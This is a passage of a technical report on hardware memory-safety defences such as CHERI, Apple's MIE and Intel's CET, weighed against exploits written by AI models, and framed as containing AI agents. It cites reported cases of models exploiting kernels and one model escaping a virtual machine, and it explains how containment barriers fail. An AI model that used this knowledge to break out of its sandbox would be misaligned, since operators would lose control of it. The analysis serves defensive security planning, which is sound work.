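CHERI's checks apply to instructions whose results the processor keeps. Speculative work that it later discards can still leave traces in the caches, which the PACMAN attack used to find check values for pointers. CHERI has no such check values, and discarded work does not leave the attacker with a new capability. But it can still leak data such as a password, which may be enough for an agent to escape containment.

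*SCHERI* (Song, Bognar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fuchs and colleagues found that an experimental CHERI processor broke the capability rules during speculation and that attackers could use this to get around memory safety. Fuchs and colleagues responded with a rule for hardware designers, the Capability Speculation Contract. Under this rule, even during speculation, the processor may access memory only with capabilities that the program already has in its registers or can reach from them.

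That rule keeps malicious code inside its compartment, which is what an operator mainly wants when the compartment contains an agent. It doesn't protect secrets that a non-malicious program handles. An encryption program, for example, is allowed to read its own key. Programmers write such code so that its timing doesn't depend on the key in normal execution, but speculation might still make the timing depend on the key in a way that an agent on the same processor could measure.

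BLACKOUT, an earlier extension of CHERI, labels secret data and stops it from influencing timing. Song and colleagues found several ways in which the processor could lose the label during speculation, and demonstrated two on BLACKOUT's prototype. This could happen because secret and public data share the stack, and the capability for the stack did not count as secret. Their design, SCHERI, treats everything on the stack as secret unless the processor has marked it as public. They proved that in their model, a program that leaks nothing through timing when run without speculation also leaks nothing when run with it. As with Morello, the proof covers the design, and a chip would have to implement that design correctly.

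### Physical faults

A capability is only as reliable as the bits that store it. Schreyer (2026), in *CHERI under Fault Injection*, used an emulated CHERI machine to place faults exactly, either changing one of those bits or making the processor skip a check. One or two faults were enough for each of four attacks: a buffer overflow, taking control of which code runs, a data-only attack and a use after free.

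CHERI's designers explicitly exclude physical attacks from their claims, so these results do not contradict them. Schreyer calls her numbers lower bounds, since a real attacker would struggle to hit one particular bit at the right moment. She notes that CHERI still makes attacks harder, because on an ordinary machine an attacker can exploit the same memory errors without a fault.

An agent usually has no physical access to the computer it runs on, but software can sometimes cause faults too, for example through Rowhammer, in which heavy use of some memory cells disturbs neighboring cells. Schreyer mentions this route but did not test it. It would matter most on shared cloud machines, where the agent's memory may sit beside somebody else's. Faults also happen by accident. She cites a Mozilla engineer's report that about 25,000 of 470,000 crash reports received in one week were possibly due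 to flipped bits.

Her proposed repairs include storing capabilities in error-correcting memory, adding an authentication code for their contents, doing critical checks twice and verifying the records the system uses for revocation. Each would need extra hardware or time, and the authentication code would again depend on a secret key.

### Devices without capability checks

Network cards, disk controllers and GPUs can read and write memory without going through the processor's cores. An attacker who controls a device that doesn't check capabilities can therefore use it to reach data that none of the attacker's own capabilities cover. Many computers have a unit that limits each device to certain pages, but pages are much larger than most objects.

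Stark, Markettos and Moore (2026) explain in *All-Caps!*, a Cambridge presentation, that CHERI needs trusted hardware and not all devices are trusted. A device with CHERI's checks built in can hold capabilities itself, as in CHERI-SIMT, a research design for GPUs. For other devices, they describe two approaches.

CapChecker sits between the device and memory and stores a short list of capabilities. The device never holds a capability itself. It requests an entry on the list, and CapChecker checks the access. Revoking a capability only requires deleting its entry, but the list has a fixed size.

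The newer approach gives devices tickets that are protected by cryptography rather than by a validity tag. An untrusted device can store a ticket and pass it on, and the system can cancel a group of tickets by deleting the key they depend on. Stark and colleagues say that it works with a full operating system and real devices at maximum throughput. Unlike CHERI's guarantee, its guarantee holds only while the keys stay secret and the codes are too long to guess, as with pointer authentication.

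An operator who lets an agent use a GPU on a CHERI machine would need one of these checks between the GPU and memory. Otherwise the GPU, its firmware and its driver become part of the trusted computing base.

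## What does the history of attacks show about these defences?

Older defences against memory corruption had clear guarantees too, and attackers got past most of them by doing something the guarantee didn't cover. The history starts with the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988. The worm exploited a buffer overflow, according to *SoK: On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations*, a survey by Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert of why defences against memory errors fail. Filardo, Laurie and colleagues (2024), several of whom work on CHERI, blame its spread on the lack of memory safety.

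### From injected code to altered data

An earlier survey, *SoK: Eternal War in Memory* by Szekeres, Payer and colleagues (2013), divides memory attacks into steps. First a pointer becomes invalid, and then the program reads or writes through it. Most defences that software makers adopted apply only after these two steps.

The classic attack placed new instructions in a buffer and changed a return address so that the program ran them. Processors gained a way to mark pages of memory as data, which they will not execute, and operating systems made the pages that hold code read-only. Together these measures stop attackers from adding their own code. Browsers are a partial exception because they translate JavaScript into new instructions while a page is open, so some of their memory has to be briefly writable and then executable. Jacobs and colleagues add that Nvidia's GPUs still lack basic protections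 that ordinary processors have had for more than two decades.

Compilers also began to put a secret value, called a canary, between a function's buffers and its return address, and to check it before the function returns. This catches an overlong name that overwrites the canary on its way to the return address. It misses a write that skips the canary, and it fails against an attacker who has read the canary's value.

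When attackers could no longer run injected code, they turned to code already in the program. By changing a return address, they can send the program to an existing function or through a series of code fragments. Using fragments this way is called return-oriented programming, which pointer authentication is meant to stop. Marking pages as data doesn't help, because every instruction that runs is in a page where code belongs.

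Attackers need to know where code is to reuse it, so operating systems started loading programs at random addresses. This stopped attacks that relied on fixed locations. Attackers responded by first using a memory error to read a pointer, which reveals where the code is. According to Jacobs and colleagues, it took researchers more than a decade to show that randomising the location of code could not stop code reuse by itself. In 2012, contestants in hacking competitions broke into Chrome four times, although it was one of the most secure browsers of its day.

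Control-flow integrity restricts where a program can jump. The compiler works out the legitimate destinations of each indirect jump or call, and the program stops if it is about to go elsewhere. Shadow stacks and pointer authentication enforce parts of this in hardware. Attackers can still choose among the permitted destinations, or leave the jumps alone and change data. Szekeres and colleagues describe a variable that records whether a user is an administrator, which works like the permission byte in the name-buffer example. They point out that a defence against such changes has to protect all variables, because only the program's meaning determines which ones matter for security.

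Defences can also weaken each other. Jacobs and colleagues cite work by Mergendahl and colleagues on C and C++ programs with control-flow checks that developers had partly rewritten in Rust. Rust and the control-flow checks each stop an attacker from redirecting the program when used on their own. In the mixed program, an error in the C or C++ code could overwrite a code pointer belonging to the Rust code, and neither protection caught it.

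Memory tagging and CHERI act at the second step, when the program uses the bad pointer. Every attack in the 2013 survey requires that step, whether the attacker wants to inject code, reuse existing code, change data or read a secret. Szekeres and colleagues already knew that stopping attacks this early would be best, but most of the stricter defences they reviewed had gone unused because they were too slow, incomplete or incompatible with existing programs. Hardware support reduces the slowdown. The history of failed defences is therefore stronger evidence against relying on pointer authentication alone than against CHERI.

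### Rowhammer

CHERI and memory tagging depend on memory keeping what a program stores in it. Main memory holds each bit as a small electric charge in a row of cells. If a program accesses one row often enough in a short time, charge leaks from neighbouring rows and some of their bits change. Researchers described this effect, called Rowhammer, in 2014. An attacker can use it without a memory error in any program and while accessing only permitted memory, but the changed bit may belong to another program or to the page tables that separate processes. Bounds and tag checks don't detect the change because no program wrote to that bit.

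Manufacturers responded with memory chips that detect heavily used rows and refresh the rows beside them. Attackers got around this defence in DDR4 memory, and newer DDR5 chips use a more sophisticated version of it. *Phoenix* tested 15 DDR5 devices and changed bits on all of them. Its attack gained full control of a computer with default settings in as little as 109 seconds.

Rowhammer now also affects GPUs. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran an ordinary user's program on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, and gained full control of the host computer. The host's IOMMU, which limits each device to certain pages of memory, did not stop the attack. Part of the attack involved out-of-bounds writes in the Linux kernel, so bounds checks in the GPU's driver might have stopped it there, even though the original fault was in the hardware.

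The GPU's error correction was off in that test. Error correction repairs one changed bit in a small block of memory and detects two. Nvidia recommends it as the main defence against Rowhammer, but Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that left it off by default, probably because it can slow such a GPU by up to 10% and uses about 6% of its memory.

Later in the year, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) showed in *GPUThor* that error correction was not enough. With error correction off, they tested four workstation GPU models and changed between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte, compared with at most 758 in earlier GPU attacks. In 387 cases two of the changed bits fell in the same block, and in two cases three did. With error correction on, the A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour, which normally makes the GPU unusable until someone resets it. They also showed that a program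 could still gain higher privileges.

These attacks need permission to run ordinary programs on the GPU, which an agent that runs machine-learning code may well have. But they worked on GPUs with graphics memory. *GPUBreach* notes that nobody had yet demonstrated Rowhammer on the high-bandwidth memory in the server GPUs that run most large AI models.

### Spectre and Meltdown

Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks published in 2018, used speculative execution to let a program learn the contents of memory it had no permission to read. Some processors carried out forbidden reads of kernel memory speculatively and discarded the results, but left traces in the caches from which Meltdown recovered the data. Operating system developers responded to Meltdown by removing most kernel memory from the page tables that are active while a program runs, and later processors fixed the flaw.

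Spectre is harder to fix because it exploits prediction itself. An attacker influences the processor's predictions so that another program, or the kernel, speculatively runs its own code in a way that reveals its secrets. *dfence* (2026) describes many variants, which researchers classify by the type of prediction they exploit. A fix for one type can leave the others exploitable.

The recent variant VMScape matters for agents in virtual machines. Processor makers had already blocked the most obvious attack, in which a virtual machine controls predictions in its host, but researchers at ETH Zurich found that the isolation between the two was incomplete. They disclosed VMScape in September 2025. According to their summary in a mailing-list post hosted by Openwall (2025), the branch predictor on every AMD Zen processor cannot distinguish the host from a virtual machine. Intel's recent processors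 do better, but the paper's abstract in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection* also lists the older Coffee Lake family as affected.

Researchers are still finding new variants. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes one from September 2026 that affects Intel, AMD and Arm processors and targets software that generates code as it runs, including in the operating system's kernel. In November, Google Cloud warned customers that three side-channel flaws in AMD's Turin server processors could leak data between processes. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports that customers had to patch their operating systems and then stop and restart their virtual machines.

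Speculative-execution attacks such as Spectre leak data, which undermines hardware defences that depend on secrets, as PACMAN and TikTag showed. Rowhammer changes bits in memory, which can also corrupt CHERI's capabilities.

### Microsoft's review of a year of vulnerabilities

In *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA*, Joly, ElSherei and Amar (2020) assessed on paper whether CHERI's rules would have blocked each memory-safety vulnerability reported to Microsoft in 2019. They concluded that CHERI, combined with other defences, would have deterministically stopped at least two thirds of them.

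The other defences account for a large part of that result. Gülmez, Englund and colleagues (2024), in *Mon CHÉRI*, give the shares for each kind of protection:

| Protection | Share stopped | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| CHERI's default protection, mainly spatial | 31% | 31% |
| Protection against reading uninitialised memory | 12% | 43% |
| Temporal safety for the heap | 24% | 67% |

Microsoft's *An Armful of CHERIs* (2022) gives 43% for CHERI with existing defences, and almost 70% once heap temporal safety is added. These figures match the table if the existing defences include software that clears memory before a program can read it. That seems likely, since Gülmez and colleagues say security analyses of CHERI usually assume such software is present. An operator who adopted CHERI without this software would get the lower figures. Type confusion, which CHERI doesn't prevent, made up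 14% of Microsoft's memory errors in 2019.

The Microsoft team also attacked a browser's JavaScript engine on an emulated CHERI machine and presented the results in slides (Joly and Amar, 2021). A known flaw involving uninitialised memory still let them read outside an object, because the engine's own allocator gave its objects 16-kilobyte bounds instead of exact ones. Developers fixed this in an experimental version of the engine.

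For their second attack, Joly and Amar planted a use after free on the stack, because no published flaw suited the limited version of the engine that ran on CHERI. They eventually got the program to run a command of their choice. Because the flaw was planted, the attack is a poor guide to how often such attacks would succeed. But it shows that one temporal error can be enough to take over a program when CHERI has no protection against old pointers to the stack. FRESCO is designed to close that gap.

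Joly and Amar still called CHERI "a game changer for the attacker". On an ordinary machine, attackers commonly use one memory error to gain the ability to read and write any address, and CHERI blocks that step. The leaks that defeated address randomisation would also help an attacker very little, because under CHERI an address alone can't serve as a pointer.

### Recorded flaws in kernels

Microsoft's review covered vulnerabilities reported across the company, but containment depends mostly on kernels and hypervisors. In *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 439 kernel vulnerabilities, 101 from FreeBSD and 338 from Linux. At least two members of the University of Utah team classified each one by the programming mistake behind it and its effect on memory.

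Li and colleagues found that CHERI would block 61% of these flaws if the kernel could revoke pointers to freed memory, but only 35% if it could not. CheriBSD's kernel currently cannot, so the lower figure is the relevant one for an operator using it today. The researchers aren't sure that a practical way to revoke these pointers exists, because kernels allocate and free memory so often. Linux, for example, allocates memory for every network packet.

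CHERI would not have stopped the kernel flaws that involved freeing the same memory twice, reading uninitialised memory, resource leaks or logic errors. It could also miss a few out-of-bounds errors, because parts of the CheriBSD kernel create capabilities that cover more than one object. But the flaws CHERI blocks include the most severe ones, which let attackers read or write kernel memory and gain privileges.

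A defence that blocks 61% of flaws may stop fewer than 61% of attackers, since an attacker may need only one flaw that still works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a kernel has ten undiscovered flaws that would each let an agent escape, and that an attacker has an independent 20% chance of finding each. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If CHERI blocks six of the ten, the chance of finding one that still works is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. For an attacker with a 50% chance of finding each flaw, the chance would fall only from 99.9% to 94%, so the same hardware would help much less against a better attacker. It would help more if the attacker needed several flaws in a row.

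### One FreeBSD flaw, two defences

In 2026 two groups tested different hardware defences against the same vulnerability, CVE-2026-4747, which an AI model had found in FreeBSD. FreeBSD's kernel copied part of a network packet into a buffer on the stack without checking that it would fit. According to FreeBSD, this let an authenticated user run code in the kernel by sending packets to the kernel's file server.

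The same code is in CheriBSD, where a researcher in Cambridge's CHERI group tested it. In *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD*, Davis reports that the researcher studied the published attacks and reproduced their first step, the overflow. The processor stopped the write at the edge of the buffer, before it changed any other memory, and the kernel crashed.

To test its shadow stack, part of its Control-flow Enforcement Technology (CET), Intel wrote experimental patches that added the feature to FreeBSD's kernel. Mhassni reports that the company adjusted the addresses in a complete published attack to match the patched kernel, then ran it twice on the same system. The attack succeeded with CET off, but when CET was on, the processor detected the first corrupted return address and the kernel halted.

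| | Cambridge's test of CHERI | Intel's test of CET |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | CheriBSD | FreeBSD with Intel's experimental patches |
| Attack | First step only | Complete published attack |
| Point where the hardware stopped it | The first write outside the buffer | The return to a corrupted address |
| Had the attack already changed other memory? | No | Yes |
| Result | Kernel crash | Kernel halt |

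Intel ran the better experiment, because it used a complete attack and confirmed that the attack worked without the defence. But CHERI provided the stronger protection. An attacker who knew about the shadow stack might use the same overflow to change other data on the stack and leave the return address alone. On CheriBSD the overflow itself fails, whatever the attacker planned to do next, so reproducing only that first step was enough to test the defence against this flaw.

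Both tests used a stack overflow, the kind of error both defences handle best. They confirm that the mechanisms work against a real flaw in a real kernel, and that CheriBSD's compiler had set the right bounds. They provide no evidence about use-after-free errors, which CheriBSD's kernel doesn't prevent.

Davis says this reduces the severity from critical to high, since an unexpected reboot is much better than an attacker in full control. A crash keeps the agent from escaping, but it also stops everything else on the host, and an agent that could trigger it repeatedly could keep the host out of service. Davis suggests that compartments might eventually limit the failure to the faulty component, and CHERI's researchers are studying this.

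Mhassni also describes a later attack on CET. Researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center found that attackers could bypass it by exploiting weaknesses in how Linux handles signals, the messages a kernel sends to a process when something goes wrong. The researchers worked with Linux's security team on patches. The processor's check was sound, but the operating system left a gap, much as the mixed C and Rust programs did.

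### Apple's six attack chains

Apple's own attack team tried to rebuild exploit chains that spyware companies had used on its devices, this time on systems with Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE). These companies' customers are typically governments, and a single chain can cost millions of dollars. When MIE blocked one step, the team tried substituting another flaw, but it could not make any of the chains work again. Apple published a chart of six of these chains that marks the steps where its allocators, memory tagging or both stopped the attack.

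The people who built those chains had no reason to plan for MIE. Apple acknowledges this and says its team also examined more recent vulnerabilities, chosen because they seemed most likely to survive MIE. The team listed every way it could find to exploit each one. Apple reports that only a few effects of memory corruption remained, and that they were too unreliable to build an attack on. This is a good answer in principle, but Apple doesn't say how many newer vulnerabilities it examined or what they were.

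The six chains are a small sample. If 39% of such chains could survive MIE, six picked at random would still all fail about 5% of the time ((1 − 0.39)⁶ ≈ 0.05). The result is therefore consistent with a defence that more than a third of chains could get past, and Apple doesn't say that it picked the chains at random. Its explanation of why they failed is better evidence than the count. Apple says that MIE blocks attackers early, when they can do very little, and that breaking one step often makes the rest of the chain useless.

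Apple, Intel and the Cambridge group all tested defences that they had helped to create. This let Apple's team start attacking MIE while it was still a concept, so the company could change the hardware in response. An outsider testing a finished phone could not have done that. But designers also choose what to publish, and they may overlook attacks that exploit assumptions they made in the design. Li and colleagues, who evaluated CHERI from outside its main research groups, put the most emphasis on what it currently misses in kernels. Microsoft was collaborating with CHERI's designers by 2022, but its team still published successful attacks.

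Spyware is also an imperfect model of a coding agent, because the agent already has permission to run programs on the machine it might attack. Jacobs and colleagues recommend evaluating defences against an attacker who has the program's source code and can run the program as often as needed to find flaws. That describes an agent on an open-source kernel fairly well. None of the published tests gave such an attacker a finished CHERI or MIE system and time to develop new methods.

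Pointer authentication had been in Apple's products for four years when researchers published PACMAN. Apple first sold devices with MIE in September 2025, so outside researchers have had little more than a year to study it.

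## Do AI models that find vulnerabilities change the value of these defences?

The exploit chains that spyware companies sell are expensive partly because few people know how to build them. That shortage makes any defence that adds weeks of expert work to an attack more effective. Some defences may have worked mainly because getting past them was slow and tedious. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, often without help.

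Hardware memory safety doesn't stop a model from finding a flaw, because the mistake stays in the program, but it can stop the model from exploiting it. Finding flaws no longer takes a leading model. *The 'Mythos Moment'*, by profserious, recounts how a research group isolated the code containing the flaws Anthropic had showcased and gave it to eight cheaper models with public weights. All eight found the best-known flaw. Examining isolated code is much easier than searching a whole kernel, but an operator should probably still expect its agents to find memory errors. Exploiting a well-defended system is harder, and most of the evidence on how well models do it is from 2026.

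### What Mythos Preview exploited

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares how often two models turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, the earlier model, which had found the flaws, succeeded twice, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

According to *Firefox 147*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation for the model, the flaws fell into 50 categories of crash, and each model made five attempts at each category. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of its 250 attempts (72.4%). With the two easiest bugs removed, the rate fell to 4.4%. Two categories account for only ten attempts, so the model must have used those two bugs in most of the other attempts too. The 181 exploits are good evidence that it can reliably exploit a suitable bug, but much weaker evidence that it can exploit most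 bugs. The test also ran the engine without the browser's sandbox and other layers of defence.

A second test covered about a thousand open-source projects. Anthropic ran each model once from each of roughly 7,000 entry points and graded the worst crash from 1 (a simple crash) to 5 (full control over which code runs next). Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels and reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs. That is about one entry point in 700, but an attacker who needs only one weak program can keep searching.

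The model's success against the Linux kernel depended on where the attack started. It found a number of memory errors that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had failed to exploit any of them. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layered defences. The model did much better as a local user, who can already run programs on the machine. In nearly a dozen cases it combined two to four flaws to gain full privileges.

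Anthropic also gave the model a list of 100 known kernel flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and successfully exploited more than half of them. One of these exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. The two exploits that Anthropic published need a network permission that most hardened machines don't grant, so a strict sandbox would probably have stopped both.

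The FreeBSD flaw that Intel and the Cambridge group used in their tests came from the same work. Mythos Preview found it and wrote the complete attack with no human involvement after the first request. The compiler had not added a canary to the vulnerable function, although from reading the code Carlini and colleagues might have expected one to prevent the attack. FreeBSD also doesn't randomise its kernel's location. A model that checks every file will find such gaps, and CHERI and memory tagging can have similar ones.

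### Results with ordinary defences switched on

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of what defences achieve against models. For each of 898 real vulnerabilities, the researchers gave each model a description of the flaw, an input that triggers it and two hours to gain unauthorised control. They first ran the tests with the defences off, then repeated the successful cases with them on.

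| Target | Flaws tested | Mythos Preview, defences off | Defences on | GPT-5.5, defences off | Defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine | 185 | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| Total | 898 | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

The defences stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and 83% of those by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Of the weaker models' exploits, they stopped about 94% of GPT-5.4's (51 of 54) and all 15 of Opus 4.6's. The share that survived rose with the model's ability, from zero to 29%, as one would expect if part of the defences' value came from the skill and patience needed to get past them.

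These were software defences, such as canaries, address randomisation and V8's internal sandbox. The test did not include pointer authentication, memory tagging or CHERI. It also let agents reset a crashed target without limit, which a real operator would not. On the other hand, Mythos Preview ran out of time on 24% of tasks under the two-hour limit, and in longer runs it was still solving new ones as the six-hour limit approached.

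Models also at times exploited a different flaw from the one they were given. Mythos Preview gained control in 226 cases, 69 of them through another vulnerability. Sometimes it had dismissed the assigned flaw as useless and searched for a better one. A defence that blocks one flaw may therefore only lead the model to try another.

In the same month, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in V8 with its sandbox on. It concluded that the models then open to the public could not reliably build what they needed to escape the sandbox. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview, which was not public, ran code of its choice in 21 of the 41 cases.

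By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on that benchmark. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) acknowledges that the model might have seen the answers in training, so the company built a new test from 20 recent V8 flaws. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 39.0% on the new test and 42.4% on ExploitGym. Mythos Preview's 157 successes on ExploitGym in May amount to 17.5%, although the conditions may have differed. In the test on recent flaws, Astra also found two previously unknown vulnerabilities and used them in an attack.

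OpenAI then had experts assess the model on a hardened browser and operating system. Astra got from a web page to running commands on the host, and separately from an ordinary user account to full privileges. OpenAI rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in an outside test on real systems, Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none at the elite level.

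Anthropic's next models improved less. Anthropic rated Mythos 5 only modestly above Mythos Preview at exploit development, and later found that Mythos 5.1 met or exceeded Mythos 5. Nearly all these figures come from the models' developers, who have an interest in impressive results. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, an independent analysis, concludes that Mythos Preview was a big jump in exploitation. Some earlier comparisons did not show this jump because the models already scored close to the maximum.

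### The exploit that survived Apple's defences

In May 2026 a small security company, Calif, announced the first public exploit of the macOS kernel on a machine with Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE). Bruce Dang found the flaws on 25 April, and by 1 May he, Dion Blazakis and Josh Maine had a working attack. It used two vulnerabilities to give an ordinary user's program full control of a Mac with an M5 chip while MIE was active in the kernel.

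Calif calls it a data-only attack, a kind that pointer authentication mostly doesn't address but that MIE is meant to stop.

Mythos Preview helped the three find the flaws and assisted throughout the rest of the work. Calif says that the model found the flaws quickly because they belonged to known classes. Getting past MIE was harder because the defence is new, and Calif credits human expertise for that step. The company wanted to test what experts and the best models could do together, so its result doesn't show how far the model would have got alone.

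Apple told reporters it was reviewing the findings. Its notes for macOS 26.5, released that week, credit Calif, Claude and Anthropic's researchers with one kernel fix. MacRumors' *Apple Alerted to macOS Security Vulnerability Uncovered With AI Tool* (2026) could not establish whether that fix stopped the exploit. Blazakis, Dang and Maine (2026) later confirmed that the fixes were in macOS 26.6. Apple's *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.6* (2026) dates that release to 27 July, about eleven weeks after Calif met Apple.

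Apple's team found no reliable way past MIE in its own testing, but outsiders had a working attack within eight months of the first MIE devices going on sale. This weakens the case Apple had made from those tests. The outsiders attacked a Mac, and Apple's main concern was spyware on phones, but the Mac's kernel had the same kind of protection.

It's harder to say how much MIE slowed the attackers down, because Calif doesn't say how long the same team would have needed on a Mac without MIE, or how many flaws the team discarded first. Six days is still very little time for a kernel exploit against a defence that took Apple five years to develop. Blazakis and colleagues had reported 38 vulnerabilities to Apple by late July, and the exploit used two. MIE may have made many of the others useless, or they may never have been suitable.

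Calif says that MIE "was never meant to be hacker-proof" and expects AI systems to find more flaws powerful enough to get past it. I think that is probably the right reading of the result: MIE still stops some flaws from being exploited, but an attacker with a model can try many more.

### Friction and hard barriers

Carlini and colleagues expect defences that impose hard barriers to remain important, and those that create friction, by making an attack tedious, to become considerably weaker. A person may give up after days of small adjustments, but many copies of a model can get through the same steps quickly.

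Some arithmetic makes the distinction more precise. Suppose each attempt gets past a defence with probability *p* and costs *c*, and the attempts are independent. The attacker then needs 1/*p* attempts on average, at a total cost of *c*/*p*. The prices below are invented:

| Defence | Average attempts | At $1,000 each | At $10 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 4-bit memory tag | 16 | $16,000 | $160 |
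| 7-bit pointer authentication code | 128 | $128,000 | $1,280 |
| 16-bit pointer authentication code | 65,536 | $65.5 million | $655,360 |
| CHERI bounds check, for a write outside the bounds | No number is enough | – | – |

When attackers can make more attempts, every defence that a single attempt has some chance *p* of defeating becomes weaker, and the short codes soon stop being an obstacle. Extra attempts don't weaken a deterministic check against the attacks it covers.

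The attacker can still look for flaws outside that scope. If a share *q* of exploitable flaws falls outside it, and finding and testing each flaw costs *f*, the average cost of reaching a usable one is *f*/*q*. The University of Utah study of kernel flaws implies that *q* is 0.65 for CHERI without revocation and 0.39 with it, so CHERI would multiply the attacker's search costs by about 1.5 or 2.6 respectively. The true factor is probably higher, since the flaws CHERI blocks include the most useful ones. But a model that reduces *f* to a hundredth would outweigh either factor many times over, even though the bounds check would be as strong as before.

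Anthropic's own examples of hard barriers show that the term is imprecise. One is the rule that memory should not be both writable and executable, which is deterministic, but attackers avoid it by reusing existing code. The other is the randomisation of the kernel's location, which depends on secrecy. Mythos Preview repeatedly got around this randomisation by using one flaw to learn the location and another to change memory. It also found a logic flaw in which the kernel disclosed an address by design.

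There is a reasonable case for Anthropic's choice, because randomisation often forces an attacker to find a second flaw, which takes more than patience. That may help explain why the model failed to exploit Linux over a network, where it had fewer ways to read the kernel's memory. But these models can find further flaws cheaply, so a barrier that only requires an attacker to find one more is likely to weaken too. It is more useful to ask whether a defence depends on luck, a secret, or correct bounds and tables.

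### When a failed attempt ends the attack

The cost of an attempt doesn't matter if the attacker gets only a few. If the operator stops an agent at its first detected failure, the agent gets a single guess. A 4-bit tag then gives far more protection than the cost in the table suggests, provided that somebody watches for the crash and acts on it.

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber escaped an ordinary virtual machine after an earlier attempt froze the host instead. An operator with an automatic shutdown rule could have ended the run when the host froze.

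Better attackers also write more reliable exploits. Cheng and colleagues describe a V8 flaw for which the public exploits worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit for it that worked almost every time, using a technique that one of ExploitBench's creators had discussed with another expert and dismissed as too complex. Cheng and colleagues note that reliability is often critical because real attackers may get only one attempt.

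Practice makes an attacker's exploit more reliable when failures come from things the attacker can study in advance, such as timing or memory layout. It doesn't help the attacker guess a tag or key that the target machine chooses at random afterwards. Hardware defences based on such secrets therefore remain as likely to stop an attacker who has practised, as long as the secrets don't leak, while many software defences that rely on an attack being awkward to carry out become less effective.

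### Fixing flaws with the same models

Defenders can use these models too. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how Mozilla fixed an unprecedented number of hidden security bugs with Mythos Preview and other models. A few months earlier, AI-written bug reports were known mostly as a nuisance, because they took seconds to produce and much longer to disprove.

*Firefox zero day Mozilla says Claude Mythos found 271 bugs* reports that, according to Mozilla, the model found 271 bugs for Firefox 150. Some were ways out of the browser's sandbox, others were weaknesses in its backup defences, and not all would have let an attacker take over a computer. Mozilla attributes much of the success to the software it built around the model, which let the model run tests and confirm its findings.

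Apple fixed 273 vulnerabilities across its products in September 2026. Zero Day Initiative's *The Apple Security Update Review for September 2026* (2026) links the number to "the new normal of AI-assisted vulnerability discovery" but gives no count of the flaws AI found. Apple's notes credit Claude in specific cases, including the kernel fix in macOS 26.5 and a browser engine fix listed in *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.5.2*.

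Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more in the long run. They compare the models to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard tool for securing open-source software. Defenders also own the systems, as profserious notes, so they can run models on private code and connect them to their existing tools.

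Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them, however. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. To avoid flooding developers, Anthropic was having people check the serious reports before sending them. It allows up to 135 days before it publishes details. Others are less careful, and *A potentially dangerous macOS security flaw went unreported* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a serious flaw that went unreported because poor AI-written reports had swamped Apple. Calif printed its MIE report and took it to Apple in person, partly to avoid the queue of reports.

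A patch protects only the machines that install it. *CISA adds Apple CVE-2024-27834 to KEV* (RodHat, 2026) covers a pointer authentication bypass that Apple fixed in May 2024. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities two and a half years later, in November 2026. Its official severity is only medium because an attacker must already be able to read and write memory to use it. RodHat points out that this score doesn't account for the rest of the exploit chain.

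Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Mythos Preview wrote exploits for known Linux flaws when given little more than their public identifiers and the code changes that fixed them, work that used to take a skilled person days or weeks. Anthropic therefore advises software makers to release fixes sooner and users to install them automatically.

Patching doesn't make hardware defences redundant, and the two can reinforce each other. Take the earlier invented kernel with ten flaws and an agent that has a 50% chance of finding each. Suppose the defender's model now finds and fixes each flaw beforehand with a probability of 90%:

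| | Chance that the agent finds a flaw that works |
|---|---|
| Neither defence | 99.9% |
| CHERI blocks six of the ten flaws | 94% |
| Patching only | 40% |
| Patching and CHERI | 19% |

CHERI halves the risk if the defender also patches flaws, but barely reduces it otherwise. These figures assume that the agent and the defender find flaws independently. If they use similar models, the defender will tend to fix the flaws that the agent would have found, and patching will work better than the table shows.

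Hardware defences work against flaws nobody has found yet, but the hardware is hard to repair. Apple fixed the two flaws behind Calif's exploit in weeks, while a weakness in the processor, like the one PACMAN exploited, can last as long as people keep the machine.

### An agent inside a sandbox

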